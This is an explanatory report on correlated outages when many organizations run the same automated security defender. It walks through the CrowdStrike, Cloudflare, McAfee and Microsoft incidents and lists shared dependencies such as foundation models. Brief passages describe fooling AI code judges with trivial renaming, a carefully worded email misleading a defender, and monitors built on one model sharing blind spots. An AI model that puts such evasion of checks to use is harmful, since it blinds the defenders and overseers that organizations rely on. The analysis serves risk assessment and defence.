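# Correlated failures when many organizations run the same automated defensive agent

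## What automated defenders do and why many organizations run the same ones

An automated defender is software that detects attacks on computers, or flaws in the programs they run, and acts on what it finds without a person approving each step. It may block a program, disconnect a machine from the network, suspend a user's account or write a fix for faulty code. Companies, hospitals and government agencies mostly buy this software from a few vendors, the largest of which are CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Vendors keep changing the software after the sale because attackers keep changing their methods. Many of these changes are content updates, which give installed defenders new detection rules or data without changing their program code.

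One mistake by a vendor can therefore reach thousands of organizations at once. Engineers call failures at several organizations correlated when they coincide more often than independent failures would. Suppose that two companies each lose their systems to a faulty defender on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both companies go down on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. If both run the same defender and every fault in it hits them both, they go down together once in a thousand days, or about once every 2.7 years.

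A monoculture is a population in which most members depend on the same product, model or component. Computer scientists took the word from farming. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) credits Geer and colleagues with arguing against monoculture in operating systems in 2003, and Bommasani and colleagues with extending the argument to shared machine-learning models.

### From a signal to an action

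The defender on each machine is a small program, usually called a sensor or an agent, that records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. The sensor can immediately block a file that matches something known to be malicious, but much of the analysis happens elsewhere. The analyst firm Gartner, quoted in Spotlight's *How does Gartner define the Endpoint Protection market in 2026?*, describes these products as agents on each "endpoint" (a desktop, laptop, phone or sometimes a server) that connect to central analytics and management consoles.

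The centre is needed because an attack is seldom recognizable from the activity on any one machine. A login at an odd hour, a new mail-forwarding rule and a burst of file changes on a server can each have an innocent explanation, but together they may be the start of a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand payment. According to Microsoft's overview of automatic attack disruption, Defender first correlates signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and finally disables or contains them.

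In one attack that Microsoft describes, the attackers waited about half an hour after their first activity, then used a stolen account to try to encrypt a company's machines over the network from a device that had no Defender sensor. Defender had already linked the account to the attack and contained the account, so the machines with sensors were not harmed. The attackers tried again the same day with other accounts and failed. Half an hour is not long for a human team to notice an intrusion, agree on what it is and get permission to lock someone out, which is the main argument for letting software do it.

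### Three generations of defender

The oldest kind of automated defender is rule-based antivirus. It compares files with a list of signatures, which are patterns taken from malicious programs that someone has already examined. It misses any malicious program that doesn't match a signature on the list.

A second generation added sensors that monitor behaviour and classifiers that label it harmless or malicious. A classifier is a program that has learned from many labelled examples how to sort new cases, and it can catch an attack that nobody has catalogued. Microsoft's attack disruption belongs mostly to this generation. Microsoft lists graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models among its components, all built for this one purpose.

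AI defenders are the third generation. They make judgements using a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many vendors build their products. They can read an email, look up related records, weigh what they find and explain their verdict in ordinary language. Newer generations add to the older ones, so a current product may well contain all three.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent shows how the newest kind handles a single alert. When an employee reports a suspicious email in Outlook, the report creates an alert, which starts the agent. The agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that security staff can see who has it. It then examines the message using the information it has about the organization. If it finds a real threat, it marks the alert a true positive and leaves the incident open for a human analyst; if it finds a false alarm, it marks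 the alert a false positive and closes it. It records its reasons in both cases. An analyst who disagrees can change the classification and, for email alerts, save the correction for the agent to use in later cases.

Microsoft says that in most organizations, more than 90% of the emails users report are false alarms. When the agent works correctly, it therefore closes about nine in ten reports without human review. Analysts check the reports it doesn't dismiss. If it wrongly dismisses a real phishing email, nobody reviews the email unless an analyst happens to go back through the closed cases.

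### What defenders do without approval

Closing alerts is the most limited of these powers, and CrowdStrike offers it too. The company says its triage function is over 98% accurate, by its own measure, and saves more than 40 hours of work a week.

Microsoft's attack disruption can suspend a user's account, block a device from communicating with others, or restrict what a suspect account may do on protected machines. A newer function, still in preview, isolates a compromised device from most of the network for a limited time. Staff can undo these actions afterwards but do not approve them beforehand. Microsoft recommends full automatic remediation in its configuration guide, and even the setting labelled "Semi" lets attack disruption act without manual approval. Customers can exclude particular accounts or devices, though Microsoft advises against it.

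Microsoft says that it holds the detectors behind containment actions to a confidence level of 99% or higher, measured on production data. It uses "confidence" to mean precision, so at least 99 of every 100 cases a detector flags should be real. That is a good rate, but it still allows up to one mistaken containment in every 100. The figure is also an average, so it does not show whether mistakes happen together, which is what matters for correlated failure. It would be about the same whether the mistakes affected different customers one at a time over a year or all happened on one afternoon.

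Smaller vendors are also releasing agents that act on their own. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. (SOC stands for security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks.) CrowdStrike (2026) lets customers set the level of autonomy for each workflow, from human approval to "fully autonomous execution".

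Governments are adding to the pressure for speed. On 3 December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents and urged organizations to arrange authorization in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). Actual use lags behind what vendors advertise, however. Gartner found in mid-2026 that security teams still made limited use of generative AI features, and that most of those features did administrative work such as summarizing incidents.

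Writing patches is the most ambitious task, and the best public measure of it is now more than a year old. That measure is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a later systematic study, ranks it as the largest competition yet for fully autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, seven teams' systems searched, without human help, 54 million lines of code from real software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of those flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

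That is 68% of the planted flaws, or about 80% of those found. (DARPA's text at one point gives 68% as the share of found flaws, and Ghanem repeats it, but the counts do not support that.) In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted flaws, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

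The 54 is the combined total for seven different systems, so an organization running any one of them should have expected fewer. Writing a patch is also a smaller step than installing it unattended on a working system. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in important software during a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026. In that programme, they had to deal with the people who maintain the software. AI models have improved a great deal since the final, so its results are best read as a lower bound on what such systems can do now.

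### Why buyers end up with the same defenders

Gartner estimates that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold about 40% of the $18 billion market for endpoint protection, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026). IDC's *Endpoint Security Market Shares 2022* (2023) put their combined share at 34.1% in the year to June 2022. Gartner and IDC may define the market differently, so the two figures only suggest that the share has grown. IDC figures published by Microsoft are easier to compare with each other, and show Microsoft's own share rising from 25.8% in 2023 to 28.6% in 2024.

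IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes the market as fragmented, with no dominant vendor and with shares that vary by customer size. But a vendor with a quarter of the world market may supply far more than a quarter of large airlines or large banks, and a fault in its product would then hit that industry much harder than its overall share suggests. Market shares also do not show how many machines, or which ones, depend on each product.

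Many organizations run the same automated defenders partly because these defenders get better with more customers. Microsoft trains its detectors on data from across its products and on past incidents at its customers. It counts 84 trillion signals a day, and CrowdStrike counts nearly four trillion events, though the two companies are not counting the same thing. In September 2026 CrowdStrike announced a shared memory for its AI agents that spans investigations and separate customers, with the slogan "What one agent learns, they all know." A buyer who joins the largest pool of customers benefits from what the vendor learns from attacks on the others, but also gets any wrong lessons the vendor fails to filter out.

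A vendor with many customers can also protect them from new attacks sooner. Once it has seen an attack at one customer, it can send a detection rule to all the others within minutes, whereas a company that wrote its own rules would have to wait for the attack to arrive. A bad rule sent through the same channel will reach customers just as fast.

Official approvals and industry rankings also steer organizations toward the same products. A security chief who has to satisfy auditors, insurers or a procurement office is safer choosing a product they already know. US federal agencies generally choose cloud services authorized under the government's FedRAMP programme, and getting that authorization takes a vendor considerable time and money. Gartner has named the same six "Leaders" in its yearly ranking since 2023. It describes Leaders as companies with "significant mind and market share", so popularity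 helps a vendor earn the label, which then makes the vendor more popular. Gartner also sees security chiefs trying to cut the number of vendors they deal with, while the vendors are buying one another. It counted 400 mergers of cybersecurity companies in 2025.

Very few companies can afford to train a foundation model good enough for an AI defender, so competing vendors may rent the same one, and market shares do not capture this overlap. CrowdStrike lets customers of its automation workspace use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, or a model of their own, according to its product page *Charlotte Agentic SOAR*. In DARPA's contest, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave all seven finalists $50,000 of credit to use their models. Ghanem points out that two organizations with entirely separate management and finances can still share blind spots because they license the same model.

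Each of these choices is sensible for the buyer, but together they make it more likely that many organizations will fail on the same day. That added risk falls largely on other people, such as passengers and patients, and no single purchase changes it much.

### How a shared defender fails

A shared defender can fail in three ways. In a crash failure, it breaks the system it runs on, and people notice at once. The standard example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty content update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

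A defender takes a wrong action when it works as built but blocks, deletes or isolates something legitimate. An attacker may provoke such an action. *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (CSO Online, 2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the isolation function to disable all of an organization's user accounts. Wrong actions can take longer to recognize than crashes because a defender may also lock accounts when it stops a real attack.

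A shared blind spot is a kind of attack or flaw that every copy of a defender misses. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ullah and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed its answer in roughly one case in six. An attacker who finds a disguise that works against one copy of a defender can expect it to work against the others, and the weakness has no visible effect until someone exploits it.

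Any of the three can strike many organizations through a common cause, which is a single fault or event that makes each of them fail directly. For example, a bad content update reaches a bank in Ohio and a hospital in Leeds separately, even if the two have no connection. Other failures spread from one victim to the next. The WannaCry worm of 2017 copied itself from computer to computer through a flaw in Windows file sharing, and a network could keep it out by blocking that traffic. One event can do both, as when a supplier's defender crashes its computers and the supplier's customers, who run a different product, have to stop work as well. Barriers between organizations slow a failure that spreads, but they don't help against a common cause, because the fault arrives through the update channel that every customer has deliberately left open.

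## How single errors in shared defenders became outages at many organizations

CrowdStrike published a detailed account of its own mistake, which makes it the best-documented fault to reach customers through an update channel. Cloudflare, which screens and delivers traffic for websites, also published one after an outage in November 2025. Two older cases, at McAfee and Microsoft, are simpler. In both, the defender ran without crashing but removed files that its users needed.

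### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike updates its sensor by releasing new versions of the program and by sending out content updates several times a day. New versions go first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. In July 2024, content updates were not released in stages, and customers received them even if they had chosen an older version of the program.

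According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the 19 July content update targeted a new misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Attackers were using the pipes in tools for controlling computers they had broken into.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a rule template and the sensor's code. The company's engineers write detection rules by filling in a template, and a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares each rule with activity on the machine. The template for named pipes had 21 fields, but the sensor's code gave the interpreter only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch reached customers in February 2024, in version 7.11 of the sensor.

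The missing value for the 21st field did no harm for almost five months, because every rule during that time had a wildcard in that field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated tests for the template also had a wildcard there, so they could not expose the problem. CrowdStrike released four rules based on the template in March and April, and they worked normally. This made the engineers more confident in the template, although none of the four rules had used the broken part.

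On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had passed both rules because it checked them against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules without trying them on a working sensor because the template had passed a stress test in March, the earlier rules had worked, and it trusted the validator.

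The sensor stored its 20 values as a list of memory addresses. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the interpreter looked for a 21st address, read past the end of the list (an out-of-bounds read), and treated the data there as an address. That address was invalid, and trying to use it caused an error. In an ordinary program, such an error closes only that program. CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error stops the whole computer. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

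This account comes from the company, which had an interest in presenting the fault as an unlucky combination. But the company published the memory record of a crashed machine, which contains 20 valid entries followed by an invalid one, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

The faulty content was a set of behavioural rules written by people, and no AI model error was involved. CrowdStrike describes the rules as "separate and distinct" from the AI on its sensor. At the time, the company released the sensor's AI models in stages but not the rules, which looked less risky because they were only data. It has since begun to stage its content updates as well.

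### How far the CrowdStrike fault spread

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. A Windows machine was at risk if it ran sensor version 7.11 or newer and was online during that time. Machines that were switched off were not affected, nor were Mac and Linux computers.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. If all of them received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it, the average rate was about 109,000 machines a minute. A human team could hardly have noticed the first crashes, connected them with the update and stopped it before it reached hundreds of thousands of machines.

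The 8.5 million computers that failed were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike sold mainly to large organizations. Its more than 24,000 customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, so the computers that failed were often ones that many other people relied on.

Air travel has the clearest figures. Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights, or 4.6% of those scheduled worldwide that day. Zurich airport suspended landings, and Berlin airport halted flights for part of the morning. In India, the airline IndiGo had cancelled 192 flights by early evening, and airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. The update went out in the middle of the working day in Asia and Australia, early in the morning in Europe and around midnight in much of the Americas.

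The outage also disrupted banks, stock markets, hospitals, emergency services, broadcasters, manufacturers, hotels, shops and petrol stations, which have little in common except the software on their computers. Estimates of the financial damage run to billions of dollars.

Countries that bought little from CrowdStrike had few problems. In China, which has tried for years to rely on its own technology, airlines and banks ran normally, although some foreign companies' branches and luxury hotels were affected. Russia and Iran, where sanctions restrict American technology, reported no disruption. This suggests that the outages occurred where the product was installed, rather than spreading from one network to the next. These countries aren't necessarily safer in general, since they may depend just as heavily on a few products of their own.

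### Why withdrawing the update did not revive the machines

Withdrawing the update protected only machines that had not yet received it. The sensor saves content updates to disk, so the faulty file was still there after a crash. The sensor's kernel component also loads early when the computer starts, so that it is running before any malicious program. A crashed machine therefore restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again, often before it could download the corrected one.

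A defender has good reason to save its rules to disk and to load early. Otherwise, it would have no rules after a restart, and an attacker could get in before it loaded. Together, however, these choices meant that the defender prevented the machine from receiving the correction the defender needed.

Some machines fetched the corrected file after several restarts on a wired connection. For many others, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, one machine at a time. If the disk was encrypted, that person first had to type a 48-digit recovery key, and some organizations had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed. On 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

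### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. One of its services, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score each request for a web page by how likely it is to come from an automated program. Website owners can set rules that automatically block requests based on this score. The model is a classifier built for this one task, so Bot Management is a second-generation defender.

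The model checks each request for a list of traits, called features. Cloudflare's systems generate a new feature file every five minutes and send it to every machine in the network. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, published the same day, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), defends this speed by saying that bot operators change their tactics quickly.

The trouble began with an unrelated improvement. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database from which the feature file comes, so that they could control access to it more precisely. The change made a second set of tables visible. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database it meant, and it now returned columns from both sets. The file normally held about 60 features and now held more than 200. (Prince describes the file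 as having doubled, but those numbers mean that it more than tripled.)

The software that reads the file sets aside memory for at most 200 features. When a file exceeded that limit, the effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, a customer was using. The newer proxy could not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw an error page. The older one kept running but wrongly gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block suspected bots therefore blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors, while those on the older proxy that did not use the score were unaffected.

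As at CrowdStrike, the defender failed while reading a data file that its own vendor had produced. Engineers usually write software to check outside input more strictly than files from their own systems. Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as carefully as input from users. The model would have scored the traffic as usual if it had received a normal file, so it was again not at fault.

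Measurements from outside Cloudflare confirm how fast the fault spread. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's monitoring service ThousandEyes, reports that a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it watches were returning errors within minutes, including those of the social network X and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack

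An automated test raised an alarm at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. Staff took about two more hours to conclude that the feature file was the cause.

The delay happened mainly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were applying the permission change to the database one part at a time. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the database, and it produced a bad file only if that part had already received the change. The whole network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault but quite like an attack that comes in waves. ThousandEyes saw the same test succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

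The attack theory became more convincing when Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at about the same time. Some of the staff concluded that someone was attacking both the network and the page. They suspected a link to a recent series of very large denial-of-service attacks, in which many hijacked devices flood a target with traffic. The first visible symptoms were in a storage service called Workers KV, where the team spent its early effort.

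Cloudflare released the database change in stages but sent the resulting file to its entire network at once. As a result, the gradual release made the fault harder to recognize, although releasing a change gradually normally makes a fault easier to contain.

Staff stopped the system from producing new files at 14:24 and had deployed a working one everywhere by 14:30. The remaining services were back at 17:06. Cloudflare could do this centrally because its defender runs on its own machines. Prince called the outage Cloudflare's worst since 2019, and the company had another outage on 5 December.

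Some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare instead of waiting for a fix. ThousandEyes saw this begin at 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X switched at about 13:40, and its service became reachable again but slower, with the network delay measured from Tokyo rising from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. These customers went without Cloudflare's bot protection while they bypassed it. Many others may have been unable to change their settings because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel uses Turnstile, another of its bot checks, which had also stopped working.

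### Defenders that removed legitimate files

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a new file of virus definitions. One definition, for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a, also matched svchost.exe, a program that Windows uses to run many of its basic services. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined the program. The computers then shut down, restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Newton (2010) warned Microsoft's customers about these failures the same day in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. McAfee's software had taken a wrong action, but users experienced it as a crash because the file belonged to the operating system.

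McAfee told customers that it had not tested that version of Windows with a current version of its own product, according to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*. According to a second-hand account in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a McAfee engineer later told customers that a colleague had changed the standard test environment to match a single government customer's, and nobody had changed it back. The engineer also admitted that McAfee had no quick way to recall a bad file, because it had already copied the file to many servers.

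McAfee issued a corrected file within the day. But organizations that used its central update tool had received the bad file faster, and they could not use the tool to repair the affected machines because those machines were offline (Bruneau, *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, 2010). McAfee told its customers' staff to carry a repair program to each computer on a portable device (instructions reproduced in ABC11, *McAfee issues manual fix*, 2010). One administrator had about 1,000 machines to visit.

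McAfee said the update affected fewer than 1% of its business customers. That figure does not show how unevenly the damage fell. One Swedish telephone company reportedly lost 17,000 machines.

A milder case involved Microsoft Defender on 13 January 2023. Defender includes an optional rule that stops macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. New detection data made this rule match ordinary shortcuts (the icons people click to open programs), and Defender deleted them. The incident began at 08:51 UTC and the corrected update came at 18:03, just over nine hours later, according to Microsoft's incident notice, which the reseller AppRiver (2023) reposted.

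The corrected update stopped further deletions but did not restore the lost shortcuts. Microsoft wrote scripts that could re-create them for many of the affected programs, and kept improving the scripts for more than a week. The instructions in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) were in their 28th version by 23 January.

Customers lost shortcuts only if they had set the rule to block. Microsoft advised them to switch it temporarily to audit mode, in which the rule records what it would have blocked but takes no action. Similarly, on Cloudflare's older proxy, the error affected visitors only if the customer had configured the defender to act on its verdicts.

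### No known outage from an AI defender's judgement

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI defender causing outages at several organizations. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many organizations never publish the causes of their outages.

Two incidents in April 2025 resemble an error by a shared defensive agent. On Saturday 19 April, administrators at many organizations found that Microsoft's Entra ID, which manages accounts and logins, had locked out some of their users. Microsoft had just introduced a function that revokes access when a user's password seems to have leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reports that the function appeared in one organization's system at five that morning and immediately began flagging accounts. Some of the flagged accounts had passwords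 that were not used anywhere else, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Microsoft blamed errors in its internal logging of tokens, the digital passes that keep users signed in, as Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reported. The function wrongly locked out users at many organizations at once, but because of bad records rather than a model's judgement.

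Three days later, a model did make the mistake. For just over two days, a machine-learning spam filter in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, marked legitimate emails from the software company Adobe as spam because they resembled spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. The harm was small, but one model made the same misjudgement for many customers at the same time. A defender that could suspend the accounts that sent or opened those emails could have done much more damage with the same error.

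AI played a different role in November 2026, when Microsoft 365, several large American banks, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages within about a week. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress that the cause was a rush to patch flaws that AI models had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report for this, which relied on three unnamed people. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave a similar explanation for the bank and NSA outages to Forlini (2026) for *'A failure of implementation'*.

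The US government, however, said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. In the published accounts, AI finds the flaws and people decide to install the patches, so no defender appears to have acted alone.

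If the explanation given to Congress is right, AI tools reveal flaws in widely used software to many organizations at about the same time, and they all hurry to patch. These organizations could then fail together even when they run different defenders. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime.

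The older cases are good evidence about AI defenders where the two kinds of product work alike. Both take updates from a vendor and act on customers' systems, so an untested change to an AI defender can reach all its users just as quickly, and the defender's wrong actions can be just as hard to undo. The cases are much weaker evidence about errors of judgement. At CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, McAfee and Microsoft, a recent change by the vendor triggered the failure, so engineers could look for that change and reverse it. An AI defender could start making a mistake without any vendor change to reverse, for example because many customers received a new kind of legitimate email, or an attacker's carefully worded one, in the same week.

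### The four main cases compared

In all four cases, the vendor stopped distributing the fault within hours. Repair times varied much more, depending largely on whether administrators could still reach the affected machines over a network. Cloudflare could reach its own machines throughout. Microsoft's customers still had working computers, so their administrators could send out the recovery scripts centrally, though the scripts could not restore every shortcut. CrowdStrike's and McAfee's customers often had to repair each computer in person.

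| Case | Trigger | Speed of spread | Kind of failure | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, April 2010 | Virus definition that matched a Windows system file | Within a day; faster through the central update tool | Wrong action that disabled the machine | Obvious to users; corrected file the same day | Often by hand, with a portable device |
| Microsoft Defender, January 2023 | Detection data that matched ordinary shortcuts | Within hours, through automatic updates | Wrong action | Missing shortcuts; corrected update after about nine hours | Scripts that re-created many of the shortcuts |
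| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | First rule to use a field for which the sensor had no value | 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | Crash failure | Obvious to users; withdrawal after 78 minutes | Often by hand; about 99% of sensors online after ten days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database change that enlarged a feature file | Whole network within minutes | Crash failure on the newer proxy, wrong action on the older one | Alarm after three minutes; cause identified about two hours later | Central; most traffic back after three hours, all services after less than six |

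## Finding what the defenders have in common

Each of these four outages began with a fault in something that many machines shared, such as a detection file or a database. Anyone assessing the risk should therefore start by listing everything a defender needs in order to run and to judge correctly. Two organizations can then check their lists for matching entries.

An organization can usually list only its own dependencies. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which covers British financial firms, points out that no single firm can see a whole sector's dependence on the same few models. Model providers, large vendors, insurers and regulators can see more of it because they deal with many firms.

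Even one defender's dependencies can be hard to trace. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's developer knows its weak points but not how others will use it, and the organization that uses the finished product may never hear of those weak points. Some risks arise only when the parts work together, so nobody in the supply chain knows about them beforehand.

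### Six layers to check

The deepest layer is the foundation model and its training data. If the model misjudges something, defenders built on it are likely to misjudge it too, whichever vendor sells them. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in April that it was integrating Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 across its Falcon platform. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) described security products that Wiz, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and TrendAI had built on Opus, and said that SentinelOne was developing one. Several of these companies are competitors. Most of the products look for flaws in customers' software and help fix them, so the list is not evidence that Opus decides what the companies' sensors block.

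A provider may keep a model's name and change the model behind it, so the name alone is not enough to identify the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked nine model providers. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently stands for. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten releases. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety tests, so a buyer who asks for the exact version has to trust the provider.

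The second layer is the vendor. Its customers depend on the same engineers, testing habits and idea of what an attack looks like, and they all lose support if it goes out of business. The update pipeline should have its own entry because one vendor may run several pipelines with different safeguards. In July 2024, for example, CrowdStrike's customers could hold back new versions of the sensor but not content updates.

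An AI defender also depends on the instructions its vendor gives the model, the records it can search and the programs it can run. A change to any of these can make the defender worse even if the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained for six weeks about its quality. The company traced the decline to three changes in the product around the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

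Threat-intelligence feeds list dangerous files, addresses and software flaws. Competing products may use the same public feed, in which case a gap in it affects them all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a widely used database of known flaws and adds details such as their severity. The Hacker News (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that since 15 April 2026 NIST has automatically added those details only for flaws that meet certain criteria. NIST (2026) also said it would move its backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Defenders that rank patches by NIST's severity ratings may therefore all lack ratings for the same flaws.

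The last layer is cloud and login services. If the vendor's cloud service fails, sensors may keep blocking known threats but lose central analysis. If the login service fails, staff may be unable to open the defender's console and undo the defender's actions. Similarly, Cloudflare's failed bot check blocked the login page of its control panel.

Customers can find many of these dependencies by reading documents or asking the vendor. A vendor's list of subprocessors, the subcontractors that handle personal data for it, often names both the cloud company and the model provider. European law generally requires vendors to tell customers about their subprocessors.

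| Layer | Who can see the dependency | Where to look | What to ask the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model and training data | The provider and the vendor; customers only if told | Press releases, subprocessor list | Which model and exact version do you use, and what do you use if it is unavailable? |
| Vendor | The customer, unless a service company chose the product | Contract, software inventory | Does the product contain a detection engine from another company? |
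| Update pipeline | The vendor; customers see part of it | Release policy, update settings | Which changes reach us whatever our settings? |
| Instructions and tools | Usually only the vendor | Change log, product documentation | Do you announce changes to the model's instructions, and do our agents share a memory with other customers'? |
| Threat-intelligence feeds | The vendor; customers in part | List of data sources | What does the defender do if an entry is missing or wrong? |
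| Cloud and login services | The customer for its own services, the vendor for the rest | Subprocessor list, network diagrams | Can we still control the defender if our login service is down? |

### Why a different vendor may have the same blind spots

Ghanem offers a finer way to compare the parts that shape an AI system's judgement, using six dimensions on which two systems can overlap to varying degrees. He wrote it for AI that builds, defends and tests software, to work out when one system would miss another's mistakes. The same dimensions also suit a comparison of defenders at different organizations.

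His first dimension is training data. Rival companies train their models on much of the same public code and documentation, so the models may misjudge what is normal in the same way. The second is lineage. Two models may descend from the same base model, or a company may have trained one to imitate the other, which is called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation can pass on a large model's exploitable weaknesses. The third covers the vendor and its training methods, and the fourth covers the tools and instructions around the model.

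The fifth is how each organization checks a verdict. A second AI model may repeat the first one's mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives this from a mathematical model in which adding monitors built on the same foundation model does not reduce the blind spot they share. A fixed rule, such as a ban on isolating certain servers, applies whatever the AI model concludes.

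Ghanem's last dimension is the standard the system uses to judge activity. If a hospital starts sending thousands of scans to a new archive overnight, two defenders that compare traffic with their own baselines may both flag the transfer as theft. A defender that checks the hospital's list of planned transfers would let the scans through, if the list is correct.

Ghanem argues that choosing a different vendor changes only the third dimension and part of the second. He cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. Ghanem leaves out update pipelines and login services because he is concerned with errors of judgement rather than whether a system stays available, but a buyer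 has to check for both kinds of problem.

A shared dependency can still be worth having. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that when a provider repairs a defect in a shared model, everyone who adopts the corrected version benefits. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which discusses decisions such as hiring and lending, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning shared algorithms merely by analogy with crop failure.

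### Errors with no update behind them

An AI defender can also start to fail when nobody has changed it. Its judgements depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed after training until someone updates them. All customers on the same version have the same weights, so when something new happens, the defender may misjudge it everywhere at once.

Suppose a maker of accounting software changes its name and emails all its customers to ask them to sign in at a new address. The email is genuine but looks very much like phishing. If an AI defender judges it malicious at one company, it will probably do the same at many others, and a defender that can suspend accounts might lock out everyone who followed the link. Copies of the same defender would make the same mistakes more often than unrelated defenders would, though they would not always agree, because they consult different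 local records and a model can answer the same question differently.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse". The paper discusses agents within a single organization, but the mechanism requires only that agents share a model and meet the same event, so it can also work across organizations.

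This kind of failure is harder to stop than a bad update because there is no faulty file to withdraw. Going back to an earlier version of the model helps only if that version would have classified the event correctly. Otherwise, the vendor has to write an exception for the event or suspend the defender's power to act on it.
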